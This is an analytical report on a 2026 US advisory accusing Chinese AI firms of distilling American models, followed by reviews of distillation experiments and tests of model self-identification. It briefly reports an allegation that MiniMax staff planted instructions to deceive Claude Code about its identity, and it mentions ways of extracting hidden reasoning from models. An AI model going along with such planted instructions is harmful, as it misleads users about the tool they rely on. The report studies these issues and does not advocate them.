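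| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude 4, Claude Opus and Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering, customer service, image and character creation | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus, Gemini models up to 3 Pro | Chain of thought, software engineering, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Nine, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 | Coding and agentic functions | Step 4 |
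| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 | Chain of thought | – |

"Agentic functions" are skills for carrying out a task in many steps with software tools. The agencies allege that Moonshot used GPT-4o data for K2 and "significant" Fable 5 data for K3. They also say MiniMax staff used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for ordinary software work, and tried to deceive it with planted instructions that presented it as a MiniMax product.

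These entries include little supporting evidence. Those for DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have the longest lists, contain no account records, sample answers, request counts for each model or excerpts from training data. The agencies say that DeepSeek used Grok 4 for training, for instance, but not how often or how they know.

The claim of "billions of tokens" is nevertheless easy to accept, and even cautious. In its September report, Anthropic counted about 190 million exchanges with Claude, which would amount to 19 billion tokens at just 100 tokens each.

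Some of the advisory's other details had already been published. In February, Anthropic reported that MiniMax had moved its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours, and the agencies repeat this, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a trade publication's review of the advisory. The agencies also refer to industry disclosures of proxy networks with tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and Just Security had already relayed Anthropic's description of such a network. Where the agencies relied on Anthropic, the advisory and Anthropic's reports are one piece of evidence rather than two.

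The agencies must have had other sources, because Anthropic's logs cover only Claude. Google, OpenAI and xAI could have supplied theirs. Anthropic does not accuse StepFun in its reports, but SecureWorld says the agencies describe StepFun pooling its employees' subscriptions and balancing the load between them. An American provider might infer that from its logs, but the agencies could also have learned it from inside StepFun.

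Anthropic's report, published two days after the advisory, does not support the agencies' claim about Moonshot and Fable. Its account of Moonshot mentions neither Fable nor K3. Anthropic might not have seen the use if Moonshot reached Fable through a cloud company that keeps its own records, or bought other customers' conversations. But because Anthropic runs Fable, it would normally have the best evidence of such use.

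The agencies wrote the advisory mainly to tell American companies how to defend themselves. Among other things, they recommend that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objects that any customer wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way of knowing.

### DeepSeek's teachers and their release dates

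The agencies say that DeepSeek used twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. Public release dates show that eight of the twelve came out after the original V3 and R1.

| Date | American model on the DeepSeek list | DeepSeek release |
|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2024 | | V3 |
| 20 January 2025 | | R1 |
| 24 February 2025 | Claude 3.7 | |
| 24 March 2025 | | V3-0324 |
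| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | |
| 28 May 2025 | | R1-0528 |
| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | |
| 21 August 2025 | | V3.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | V3.2-Exp |
| 1 December 2025 | | V3.2 |

Later versions explain part of the mismatch. DeepSeek kept using the name V3 for updates until the end of 2025, so it could have trained V3.2 on answers from both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It could have trained the March update of V3 on answers from Claude 3.7, and the May update of R1 on answers from Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews.

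But R1-0528 was the last version of R1, and GPT-5 came out ten weeks after it. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September, which is also too late to count as mid-2025. Neither model can have helped to train any version of R1 unless DeepSeek had access to it long before its release, which the agencies do not suggest. Without such access, the agencies' sentence as written is wrong about at least these two models. The agencies may have listed every model DeepSeek queried over a longer period and then attached that list to DeepSeek's two best-known models. In that case, the records of access could be accurate even though the link to R1 is not.

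The original R1 matters most here because it started the dispute. Only the older OpenAI models on the DeepSeek list could have contributed to it. These include GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which do not produce the long chains of thought that R1 became known for. OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that R1 rivaled, had been available in preview since September 2024 but is not on the list. The list therefore gives little support to the theory that DeepSeek obtained R1's reasoning by copying o1. It better supports the more modest claim that DeepSeek used GPT models to write or grade ordinary training examples.

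The entries for MiniMax and StepFun fit the models' release dates better. MiniMax released M2 on 27 October 2025, three weeks before Google released Gemini 3 Pro, but it could have used Gemini 3 Pro for the M2.1 update in December. All nine models listed for StepFun were available by mid-December 2025, which fits the period the agencies give.

### Odd entries and an open model

Moonshot's list names 17 different American models, not the 18 that CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* counts, because "Nano Banana" is the nickname of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which has its own entry. That model generates pictures, so it would have been an odd source of training data for the mathematics and software engineering skills that the agencies say Moonshot was after. The list also includes "GPT-3", although OpenAI had shut down the original GPT-3 models in January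 2024. The agencies may mean GPT-3.5, or o3, a much stronger model. DeepSeek's list includes "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", names OpenAI has not used, which probably refer to GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

These errors suggest that someone copied names from logs, menus or reports without checking them against the companies' catalogs. The accusations could still be true, but the errors are a reason to be careful with the other details.

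OpenAI released GPT-oss-20b, a small model, in August 2025 with open weights under the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, including commercially. The license does not forbid training other models on GPT-oss-20b's answers. OpenAI added a short usage policy in which it essentially asks users to obey the law. It also left the model's full chain of thought visible, which it does not do for its closed models. Moonshot could download GPT-oss-20b in Beijing, run it on its own computers and train Kimi on the output without needing an OpenAI account or breaking any terms of use. If Moonshot used a copy hosted by an American cloud company, that company's terms might apply.

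The agencies define the misconduct as extracting "restricted proprietary functionalities", but GPT-oss-20b is neither restricted nor proprietary in any ordinary sense. Its inclusion shows that the list mixes permitted and unauthorized distillation. A model running on Moonshot's own machines leaves no trace in any American provider's logs, so the agencies either saw Moonshot use a hosted copy or had information from within the company.

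### The $5.6 million figure

The agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million "misleading", saying it omits the cost of data obtained through distillation. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which gives the chip-hours and rental cost of each training stage.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
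| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

DeepSeek says its $5.6 million total excludes earlier research and trial runs. The total also excludes salaries and the price of the chips, which would have been about $60 million for 2,048 chips at around $30,000 each. R1 is not included either, and DeepSeek later reported another $294,000 for it. DeepSeek had not claimed that $5.6 million was the price of building a frontier model, though many journalists and investors treated it that way.

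Whether the agencies' objection holds depends on what they mean by the "true cost" of the data. If they mean the price DeepSeek would have paid for it, that price is small. In late 2024 OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o's output, so a billion tokens cost $10,000. Ten billion tokens would have added $100,000, less than 2% of the published total, unless DeepSeek also sent very long prompts. Pretraining makes up more than 95% of that total, and distillation could not have saved much of it unless DeepSeek used far more of the teacher models' answers in pretraining than the agencies allege.

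The objection is stronger if the agencies mean what American companies spent developing the teacher models. OpenAI spent far more than $5.6 million on GPT-4, and a developer with no stronger model to learn from would have to pay people to write examples or find better methods by trial and error. A government that wants to know how cheaply China could build such models on its own should count those costs, but the agencies don't estimate them. SecureWorld observes that the agencies use DeepSeek's own numbers against it and offer no independent accounting.

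### How central distillation was, and what Beijing knew

The agencies' boldest claim is that distillation is "not a supplement" to the six companies' model development but "the critical core of it". They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is weak because the number of requests measures the companies' effort and is poor evidence of how much their models improved. Ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of V3's pretraining data, but fine-tuning datasets are much smaller than pretraining datasets and can still change a model's behavior a great deal. Showing that distillation was the core would require estimating how much worse the Chinese models would be without it.

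The individual entries are also more modest than the summary. The agencies say that Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun distilled American models to "improve" their own, often in particular skills such as coding. A company can improve its model's coding this way and still do most of the development itself. On the day of the advisory, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further than the agencies, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". His conclusion would follow only if Chinese developers did little besides distill American models.

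The agencies are more cautious about the Chinese government's role, saying the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts usually use "likely" for a probability of roughly 55% to 80%. Being aware of the campaigns is also far from directing them, as The Next Web stresses, and SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state directed them.

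Beijing almost certainly knew about the alleged distillation by 2026, since American companies had published their accusations and the Chinese foreign ministry was answering questions about them. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes Chinese academic and industry papers from 2024 to 2026 that explain how to distill leading models, including against their owners' wishes. Because anyone can read these papers, they are better public evidence of the practice in general than anything in the advisory, although a university's paper cannot show what DeepSeek or Moonshot did. The claim that Beijing knew would be more significant for late 2024, when few people outside the industry had heard of distillation, but the agencies do not say when they think Beijing found out.

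### The Chinese replies

Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry, responded on 9 September. In China Daily's version of her remarks, *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026), she urged Washington to "refrain from making unfounded accusations and smearing China" and credited the country's progress in AI to self-reliance and open cooperation. She also called for the two countries to work together. Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet later that month.

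The commerce ministry gave a fuller answer the same day, as Chen and Li (2026) reported in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* for the state-run Global Times. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, and described the advisory as an attempt to suppress competition and monopolize computing power. The ministry considers distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use to learn from one another's models. It had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and it now accused Washington of a double standard. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese companies.

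Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web, which cites Bloomberg. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, also got no immediate reply from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot or Z.AI.

The commerce ministry denies the allegations and also defends distillation as a practice. The defense has some merit, since American companies do distill models and Chinese open-weight licenses often allow it. But it doesn't address the fake accounts and resellers, and the US agencies already accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. The denial would be more persuasive if it addressed specific claims. The ministries could have pointed out that GPT-5 was released after R1, or that anyone may use GPT-oss-20b,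 but they did neither in their published replies. Chen and Li write that the advisory "provided no evidence". The agencies did give details, so this is fair only in the sense that readers cannot verify them.

### Right but uncheckable

An intelligence agency may know something because it intercepted messages, recruited an employee or received a company's confidential records. If it publishes an intercepted message, the senders may work out how the agency got it and change their habits. The agency therefore publishes its conclusion and withholds the evidence, so outsiders can judge the conclusion only by the agency's track record and any details they can check against public facts.

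US agencies have a mixed record on claims that outsiders could not check at the time. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for breaking into Sony Pictures, and many security experts doubted it because the bureau showed so little evidence. Most of those doubts disappeared in 2018, when the Justice Department published a long criminal complaint that traced the attack through email accounts and reused code. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, which outsiders also could not check.

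The agencies could make the advisory much easier to test without exposing a source. They could specify the version of each Chinese model and when its developer first used each American one, which would resolve the problem with R1. They could also mark which claims came from company logs and which from their own intelligence, so readers wouldn't count Anthropic's evidence twice. American providers could publish request counts for each teacher model, including Fable, and a sample of the prompts. To link those requests to a finished model, the agencies would need evidence from the Chinese side, such as a training file or an internal message, which they would probably release only in a court case, as the Justice Department did with the Sony evidence. The agencies labeled the September text version 1.0, so they can correct the dates and model names in the next version.

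## Training experiments: what a model gains from another model's answers

Experiments on smaller models can measure how much a student model gains from training on a teacher model's answers, which cannot be determined from account logs. Several groups have compared a student's test scores before and after such training. The gains depend partly on how much of the teacher's output the student is trained on.

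### Matching the teacher's probabilities

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique distillation. They wanted to compress large neural networks into small ones that take less computation to run. A network that labels photographs gives a probability to every possible label. For a picture of a BMW, it may give "BMW" nearly all the probability and still give "garbage truck" far more than "carrot". These probabilities contain information about which things resemble each other that the training label "BMW" lacks.

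The network first computes a score zᵢ for each label i, then turns the scores into probabilities:

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Suppose the scores for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 5, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1 the probabilities are 94.7%, 4.7% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 3 they are 64%, 24% and 12%, so the unlikely labels have more influence on training. The student learns by minimizing this loss:

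L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ − w log q(correct label)

Here pᵢ is the teacher's probability for label i and qᵢ is the student's, both at the raised temperature. The first term is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The factor T² offsets the weaker training signal at high temperatures. The second term, computed at a temperature of 1, falls as the student gives the true label a higher probability. Its weight w is usually small.

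Hinton and his co-authors tested whether a small network could learn from a large one's answers, using images of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors and the small one made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's probabilities, it made only 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its general bias against that digit, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave to "3" for images of other digits, such as an oddly written 2.

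A language model does the same with tokens instead of labels. At each position in a text, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which often contains more than 100,000 tokens.

### What an API leaves out

Customers of a closed model receive its text but not these probabilities. Interconnects therefore says that distillation in the original sense is impossible through an API, and that "synthetic data" describes today's practice better. The student instead learns to make the teacher's written answer as likely as possible:

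L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

In this formula, x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t of the teacher's answer, and q is the probability the student assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token the student gave a 50% chance adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token it gave a 1% chance adds 4.6. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) uses the same loss for coding agents. The student learns to reproduce the reasoning and action in each of the agent's steps, given the task and the results of earlier steps.

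This is the 2015 formula with the teacher's probability set to 100% for the token it wrote and to zero for all others. A developer can recover some of the missing information by asking the same question many times. If a teacher begins its replies with "From" 70% of the time and "The" 30% of the time, a hundred replies will show roughly that split. But the developer has to pay for all hundred, and the replies soon diverge, so they provide much less information about later tokens.

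Losing the chain of thought is more serious. If a teacher model answers a question about a train journey with only "2 hours 35 minutes", the student model learns little about how to solve the next problem. Nathan Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that data without the reasoning would be very hard to train on. According to Interconnects, fear of distillation is probably why Google began hiding Gemini's reasoning, which early academic work on reasoning models had used. The need for reasoning data would also explain the instruction Anthropic found in Alibaba's requests, which made Claude write out its reasoning.

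### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student that only ever copies good answers gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer itself and the teacher evaluates every token of it. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe a version that Xiaomi used for its MiMo-V2-Flash model. They first fine-tune a general model. They then train separate copies of it with reinforcement learning, one for each subject, which gives them an expert in mathematics, another in software and so on. Finally the student, another copy of the general model, answers a question and the expert in that subject computes how likely it would have been to write each token. The student minimizes

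L = (1/n) Σₜ Σᵥ q(v) log [q(v)/p(v)]

where n is the length of the answer, v runs over the possible tokens at each position, q is the student's probability and p the teacher's. In practice the training program can simply use log p(yₜ) − log q(yₜ) as a reward for each token the student wrote. If the student gave a token a 50% chance and the teacher would have given it 5%, the reward is −2.3 and training makes that token less likely.

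Ma and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with ordinary fine-tuning on the same experts' written answers, using Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B as the student. The comparison gives a rough measure of what a developer loses when it has only text. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, the student began at 35.8% and the software expert scored 51.2%. Fine-tuning on text raised the student to 45.8%, and on-policy distillation raised it to 50.4%. Averaged over mathematics, following instructions and software, fine-tuning on text closed 82% of the gap to the experts, and on-policy distillation closed 94%. So fine-tuning on text gives most of the benefit, at least if the text includes the reasoning and comes from a closely related model.

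On-policy distillation is now common. Nvidia trained expert teachers for software, office work and search and distilled them into one student, according to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how Xiaomi combines the teachers' signal with rewards for correct results. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) reports that the average score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 43.5 to 52.8, and that 16 well-chosen prompts per subject worked as well as the full set. The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Closed models such as Claude do not provide these, so a Chinese developer can use only its own models or open-weight ones as teachers.

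Claude can still grade a student's attempts, since a grade is ordinary text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used its own V3 model to compare pairs of answers, judging each pair four times with the answers in random order. DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer was clearly better and used them to train a separate reward model, which then graded answers during reinforcement learning. The comparisons required at least 264,000 judgments, so the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February 2026 could have covered a good part of a similar project. For mathematics and code, DeepSeek checked answers with fixed rules and test programs instead, because a student can learn to get high grades from a reward model without solving the problem.

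| Method | What the teacher must provide | Available from a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for every possible token | No |
| Fine-tuning on answers with reasoning | Text, including the chain of thought | Only if the model reveals or writes out its reasoning |
| Fine-tuning on bare answers | Text | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities for the student's text | No |
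| Grading | A score or comparison | Yes |

### Distillation or reinforcement learning

DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning in January 2025, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B as the base for both. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. The same base model scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples produced with R1, without reinforcement learning.

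The result was very different for a larger model. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to the pretrained V3, which has about twenty times as many parameters, without first training it on example answers. V3's score on the same competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the model finds, and a stronger base model finds them more often. The web pages in V3's pretraining data may have included some AI-written reasoning, but V3 did not need a set of examples from a teacher model before reinforcement learning.

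R1-Zero, the model trained this way, mixed languages and wrote answers that were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand example conversations and then applied reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to cover R1, reports that DeepSeek then had its own intermediate model write many candidate answers and selected the best for the later fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples. By this account, an outside teacher model would have been most useful for the first few thousand examples. The account is DeepSeek's own, but the method does work without a teacher, because a developer can sample many answers from its own model, keep the correct ones and train on those.

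Tasks that take many steps are harder to learn without examples. In *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) trained Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B to fix software and work at a command line. The teacher was GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Z.AI. The scores below are averages over three tests.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2.7 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 3.6 |
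| 10,000 recorded GLM-4.7 sessions | 15.1 |
| The same sessions, then reinforcement learning | 21.7 |

Reinforcement learning alone achieved almost nothing here, because the model succeeded too rarely. After distillation, it added 6.6 points, about half the gain from distillation. Distillation also took little compute. Fine-tuning on 10,000 sessions takes about 160 chip-hours, compared with about 1,100 on older chips for the reinforcement learning. The 160 chip-hours don't include generating the teacher's sessions.

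The same study also suggests that reinforcement learning can replace much of a teacher model's data once a student has learned from some of it. On a wider set of seven tests, a student trained on 10,000 GLM-4.7 sessions and then on 5,000 reinforcement learning tasks scored 27.9, while one trained on 100,000 sessions without reinforcement learning scored 27.4. A developer that lost access to its teacher after collecting a modest set of examples could therefore use reinforcement learning to make up for much of the missing data.

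### How far imitation goes

For *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 experiments to find out what makes a good set of reasoning examples. Their final set has 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, the teacher model, generated the answers. Fine-tuning on this set raised the average score of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct across twelve tests from 24.0 to 55.3. On AIME 2025, which they had not used when designing the set, the score rose from 8.0% to 53.3%.

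DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model averaged 42.9 on the same twelve tests. Two other groups trained that model further with reinforcement learning, and their versions averaged 52.9 and 51.6. Better examples therefore produced at least as much improvement as reinforcement learning did, although the comparison isn't exact because DeepSeek started from a different version of Qwen2.5.

The choice of questions mattered more than the choice of teacher. With R1 as the teacher in every case, the best source of programming questions led to an average score 17 points higher than the worst. Filtering out answers that seemed wrong did not help, which suggests that the student mainly learned how to work through a problem. The most useful way to enlarge the training set was to ask the teacher each question 16 times. A developer with access to a strong teacher therefore still has to find good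 questions, which Lambert says is often the hardest part of building such a set today.

Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, fine-tuned the Allen Institute's model of the same name on about 2.25 million examples, with reasoning mostly from QwQ-32B and R1. After this imitation stage, they trained it on pairs of better and worse answers and finished with reinforcement learning. Olmo 3.1 is the same 32-billion-parameter model after about three times as many steps of reinforcement learning.

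| Olmo 3 Think 32B after | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | IFBench (precise instructions) | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on teachers' answers | 66.2 | 37.0 | 85.3 |
| Training on answer pairs | 70.7 | 34.4 | 85.2 |
| Reinforcement learning (Olmo 3) | 72.5 | 47.6 | 85.4 |
| Longer reinforcement learning (Olmo 3.1) | 78.1 | 68.1 | 86.4 |

The model already solved two thirds of the competition problems after fine-tuning. The later stages added 12 points in mathematics and 31 in following instructions, but almost nothing in general knowledge. More imitation would not have produced the same gains, because the model got worse when the team fine-tuned it further on answers from Qwen3-32B. The same answers helped when the team paired them with poorer ones and trained the model to prefer the better answer.

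Distillation can also take place before the final stages of training. The Allen Institute included reasoning examples and instruction data in the last part of pretraining, sometimes called midtraining. The base model's average math score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 during a midtraining stage of 100 billion tokens per run. Much of that text was other mathematical material, so only part of the gain can come from teacher models' answers.

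Generating training data with another model takes a lot of computing power. According to Interconnects, the Olmo team used millions of chip-hours on a government supercomputer, as well as cloud credits, to produce synthetic data. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.4 million chip-hours. The figures are not directly comparable because the chips differ, but generating the data was clearly a large part of the project. When a developer queries Claude instead, American chips do this work. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more computing power, which is especially valuable to companies that have money but cannot buy enough chips. On this view, chip controls make distillation more attractive.

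### The strongest model is not always the best teacher

Guha and colleagues compared three teacher models using the same questions. R1 beat QwQ-32B on several tests, by 23 points on one set of science problems, but the students trained on QwQ-32B's answers did better than those trained on R1's. With mathematics questions, QwQ-32B's students averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 for R1's and 30.6 for those of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

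Raoof and colleagues found that the choice of teacher model made a larger difference when training agents. They collected 10,000 sessions from each of five models and trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set.

| Teacher | Developer | Student's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | 18.6 |
| GLM-5 | Z.AI | 18.3 |
| GLM-4.7 | Z.AI | 18.2 |
| GLM-4.6 | Z.AI | 16.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | 11.9 |

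GPT-5.3-Codex did best of the five on these tests but was the worst teacher. Raoof and colleagues ranked GLM-4.7 first because they gave the three tests equal weight after adjusting for how widely the scores varied. One likely reason GPT-5.3-Codex taught poorly is that OpenAI hides its models' chain of thought, so the sessions would have shown the actions but little of the reasoning behind them. If that is the explanation, hiding the reasoning works as a defense, and a developer that got around it might learn much more. Even so, a student of GPT-5.3-Codex scored about 12, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model.

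Training can also fail when the teacher is too different from the student. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics expert with the much larger and stronger Qwen3-235B-A22B. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5% to 51.6%, whereas training with the original expert had raised it to 65.3%. With another version of the loss, training collapsed and the student solved almost nothing. The stronger teacher gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, so the student mostly learned what to avoid. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also notes this sensitivity to differences between teacher and student. The experiment used the teacher's probabilities rather than its written answers, so it does not show that training on Claude's answers would harm a Chinese model.

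These results lower the likely value of any one American model. The three best teachers in the agent experiment, all Chinese open-weight models, scored within half a point of each other, so a developer that lost access to one could have used another. American researchers regularly use such models as teachers. *OpenThoughts* and *Olmo 3* both relied on Chinese teachers, and in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), GLM-5.2 wrote most of the roughly 430,000 example sessions. In the other direction, a Chinese team, Ma and colleagues, used OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b to write examples of following instructions.

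Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and Z.AI trained on Claude's answers. If so, some of what makes Kimi and GLM good teachers may have come from Claude, and a student of GLM-4.7 would be learning indirectly from an American model. The experiments can't separate Claude's contribution from the Chinese developers' own work. A Chinese developer without access to Claude could keep using today's Kimi and GLM models as teachers, but it might miss what their successors could have learned from the next Claude.

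### The dispute over how much distillation adds

In a September 2026 advisory, American security agencies called distillation "the critical core" of model development at six Chinese companies. Lambert considers distillation a useful start to a much longer process. He thinks it helps most when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as the research-level physics problems in the CritPt test. The developer can collect a first set of answers from a leading model and fine-tune on them. It still has to generate and filter more data and run extensive reinforcement learning to approach the level of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. According to Interconnects, most of the text used in reinforcement learning has to come from the model being trained, so a developer can't get it from Claude.

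Lambert also thinks Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to affect Kimi K3 and would be too expensive to use as a grader. The release dates left enough time for a short round of fine-tuning, but the Olmo team's experience suggests that adding a new teacher's answers to a nearly finished model can easily make it worse. Moonshot would have had little time to find out which answers helped.

Lambert is a member of the Olmo team, so he has direct experience of this work and an interest in the reputation of open models. The published experiments support him on mathematics with a strong base model, where DeepSeek achieved most of the improvement with reinforcement learning alone. They give more support to the officials on agents, the skill that Anthropic says Moonshot and MiniMax were after. On agent tasks, a small model could hardly begin without a teacher, and the teacher's examples contributed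 more than reinforcement learning did. Human experts can also write such examples, so developers don't have to get them from Claude. Interconnected argues that China could build its own data industry if developers needed one, because the business is easy to enter. It expects the end of distillation to be a temporary setback for some independent laboratories.

The experiments count against Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that Chinese companies can never get ahead by distilling American models. In the final version of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, the student beat its teachers on five of seven tests, by up to 1.8 points. According to Interconnects, Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Opus, largely because of distillation from Opus. These students had far better access to their teachers than an API customer would, and their leads were small. But there is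 no fixed limit on how much a student can improve if it continues training with reinforcement learning.

The published experiments don't measure how much American models' answers contributed to a leading Chinese model. No outsider has trained a model of that size both with and without those answers. Most of the student models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, and larger models may need a teacher less. Nearly all the students were Qwen models, whose earlier training may already have included other models' answers. The experiments rarely used closed American models as teachers, perhaps because of their terms of use.

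A comparison at moderate scale would cost less than $1 million plus the price of Claude's answers. It would take two training runs, one with the answers and one without, each similar to all of Olmo 3's training after pretraining, which took about nine days on 1,024 chips, or roughly $440,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Anthropic could go further without breaking anyone's terms of use by fine-tuning two copies of the pretrained base version of Kimi K2, which Moonshot published in July 2025, and adding Claude's answers to only one. Chinese developers may already know the result for their own models, since training with and without a data source is a standard way to decide whether to keep it.

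## Tests on released models: can they reveal whose answers they learned from

A model may carry traces of another model whose answers it was trained on. Some tests for these traces require the trained model's weights, while others need only API access.

Each test compares an observation with a null hypothesis, which is what the examiner would expect to see if the developer had never trained on the teacher's answers. That expectation is hard to know because people have filled web pages, forums and code repositories with chatbot text since late 2022, and every developer pretrains on the web. A Chinese model can therefore pick up habits from ChatGPT or Claude even if its developer never queried either one.

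### Models that call themselves Claude

Soon after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it often introduced itself as ChatGPT. Lambert attributes such errors to fine-tuning on another model's answers, which teaches the new model groups of tokens that often occur together, such as "I'm Claude". He thinks the new model is likely to pick up that phrase only if its developer has obtained the other model's reasoning as well as its final answers.

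In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how often models misidentify themselves. They began with 50 prompts meant to get around a model's trained self-description, and a program kept rewriting the prompts that worked. Their strict count includes only replies where a model claims to be another known system. By that count, DeepSeek-V3 scored 25% and R1 29%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious replies. When Lee and colleagues excluded prompts containing identity-related words, the DeepSeek scores fell to 7% and 5%.

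The study also gives good reason to doubt that such scores measure distillation. The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 29%, as high as R1, while Meta's fine-tuned version scored 8%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B fell from 21% to zero after fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues conclude that pretrained models are more heavily distilled, but a simpler explanation is that these models were trained on many chatbot conversations from the web and have not yet been trained to give their own names.

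*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) tested 16 newer models with indirect questions. In one prompt, the model had to complete the label "This creation was developed by" for a museum exhibit about itself fifty years from now. Each model went through 90 or 120 conversations, with up to three follow-up questions in each, and Google's Gemini judged the results. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 82% of conversations, Qwen3.5-Plus in 74%, StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash in 66% and Kimi K2.5 in 61%. Most of the false claims named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Nano and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast were close to zero.

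The next versions scored far lower, with Kimi K2.6 at 11% and Qwen3.6-Plus at 14%. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's answers to train both Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 3.6. If that is true, the drop shows only that Alibaba cleaned its data or trained the later model more thoroughly to give its own name. A low score therefore does not rule out that a developer trained on another model's answers. A high score is only weak evidence of such training, because nobody has established how often a model would misidentify itself without it. Krishna and Jain call their results correlational.

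### Similar answers and similar style

Lee and colleagues also had a judge model rate how closely other models' answers resembled GPT-4o's, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Qwen-Max 4.17, compared with 3.74 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.63 for Llama 3.1 70B. Microsoft's Phi-4, which was openly trained partly on GPT-4o's output, scored 4.05, about the same as DeepSeek-V3. But Mistral Large 2, from France, scored 3.90, so the scores don't clearly separate models that learned from GPT-4o from those that didn't.

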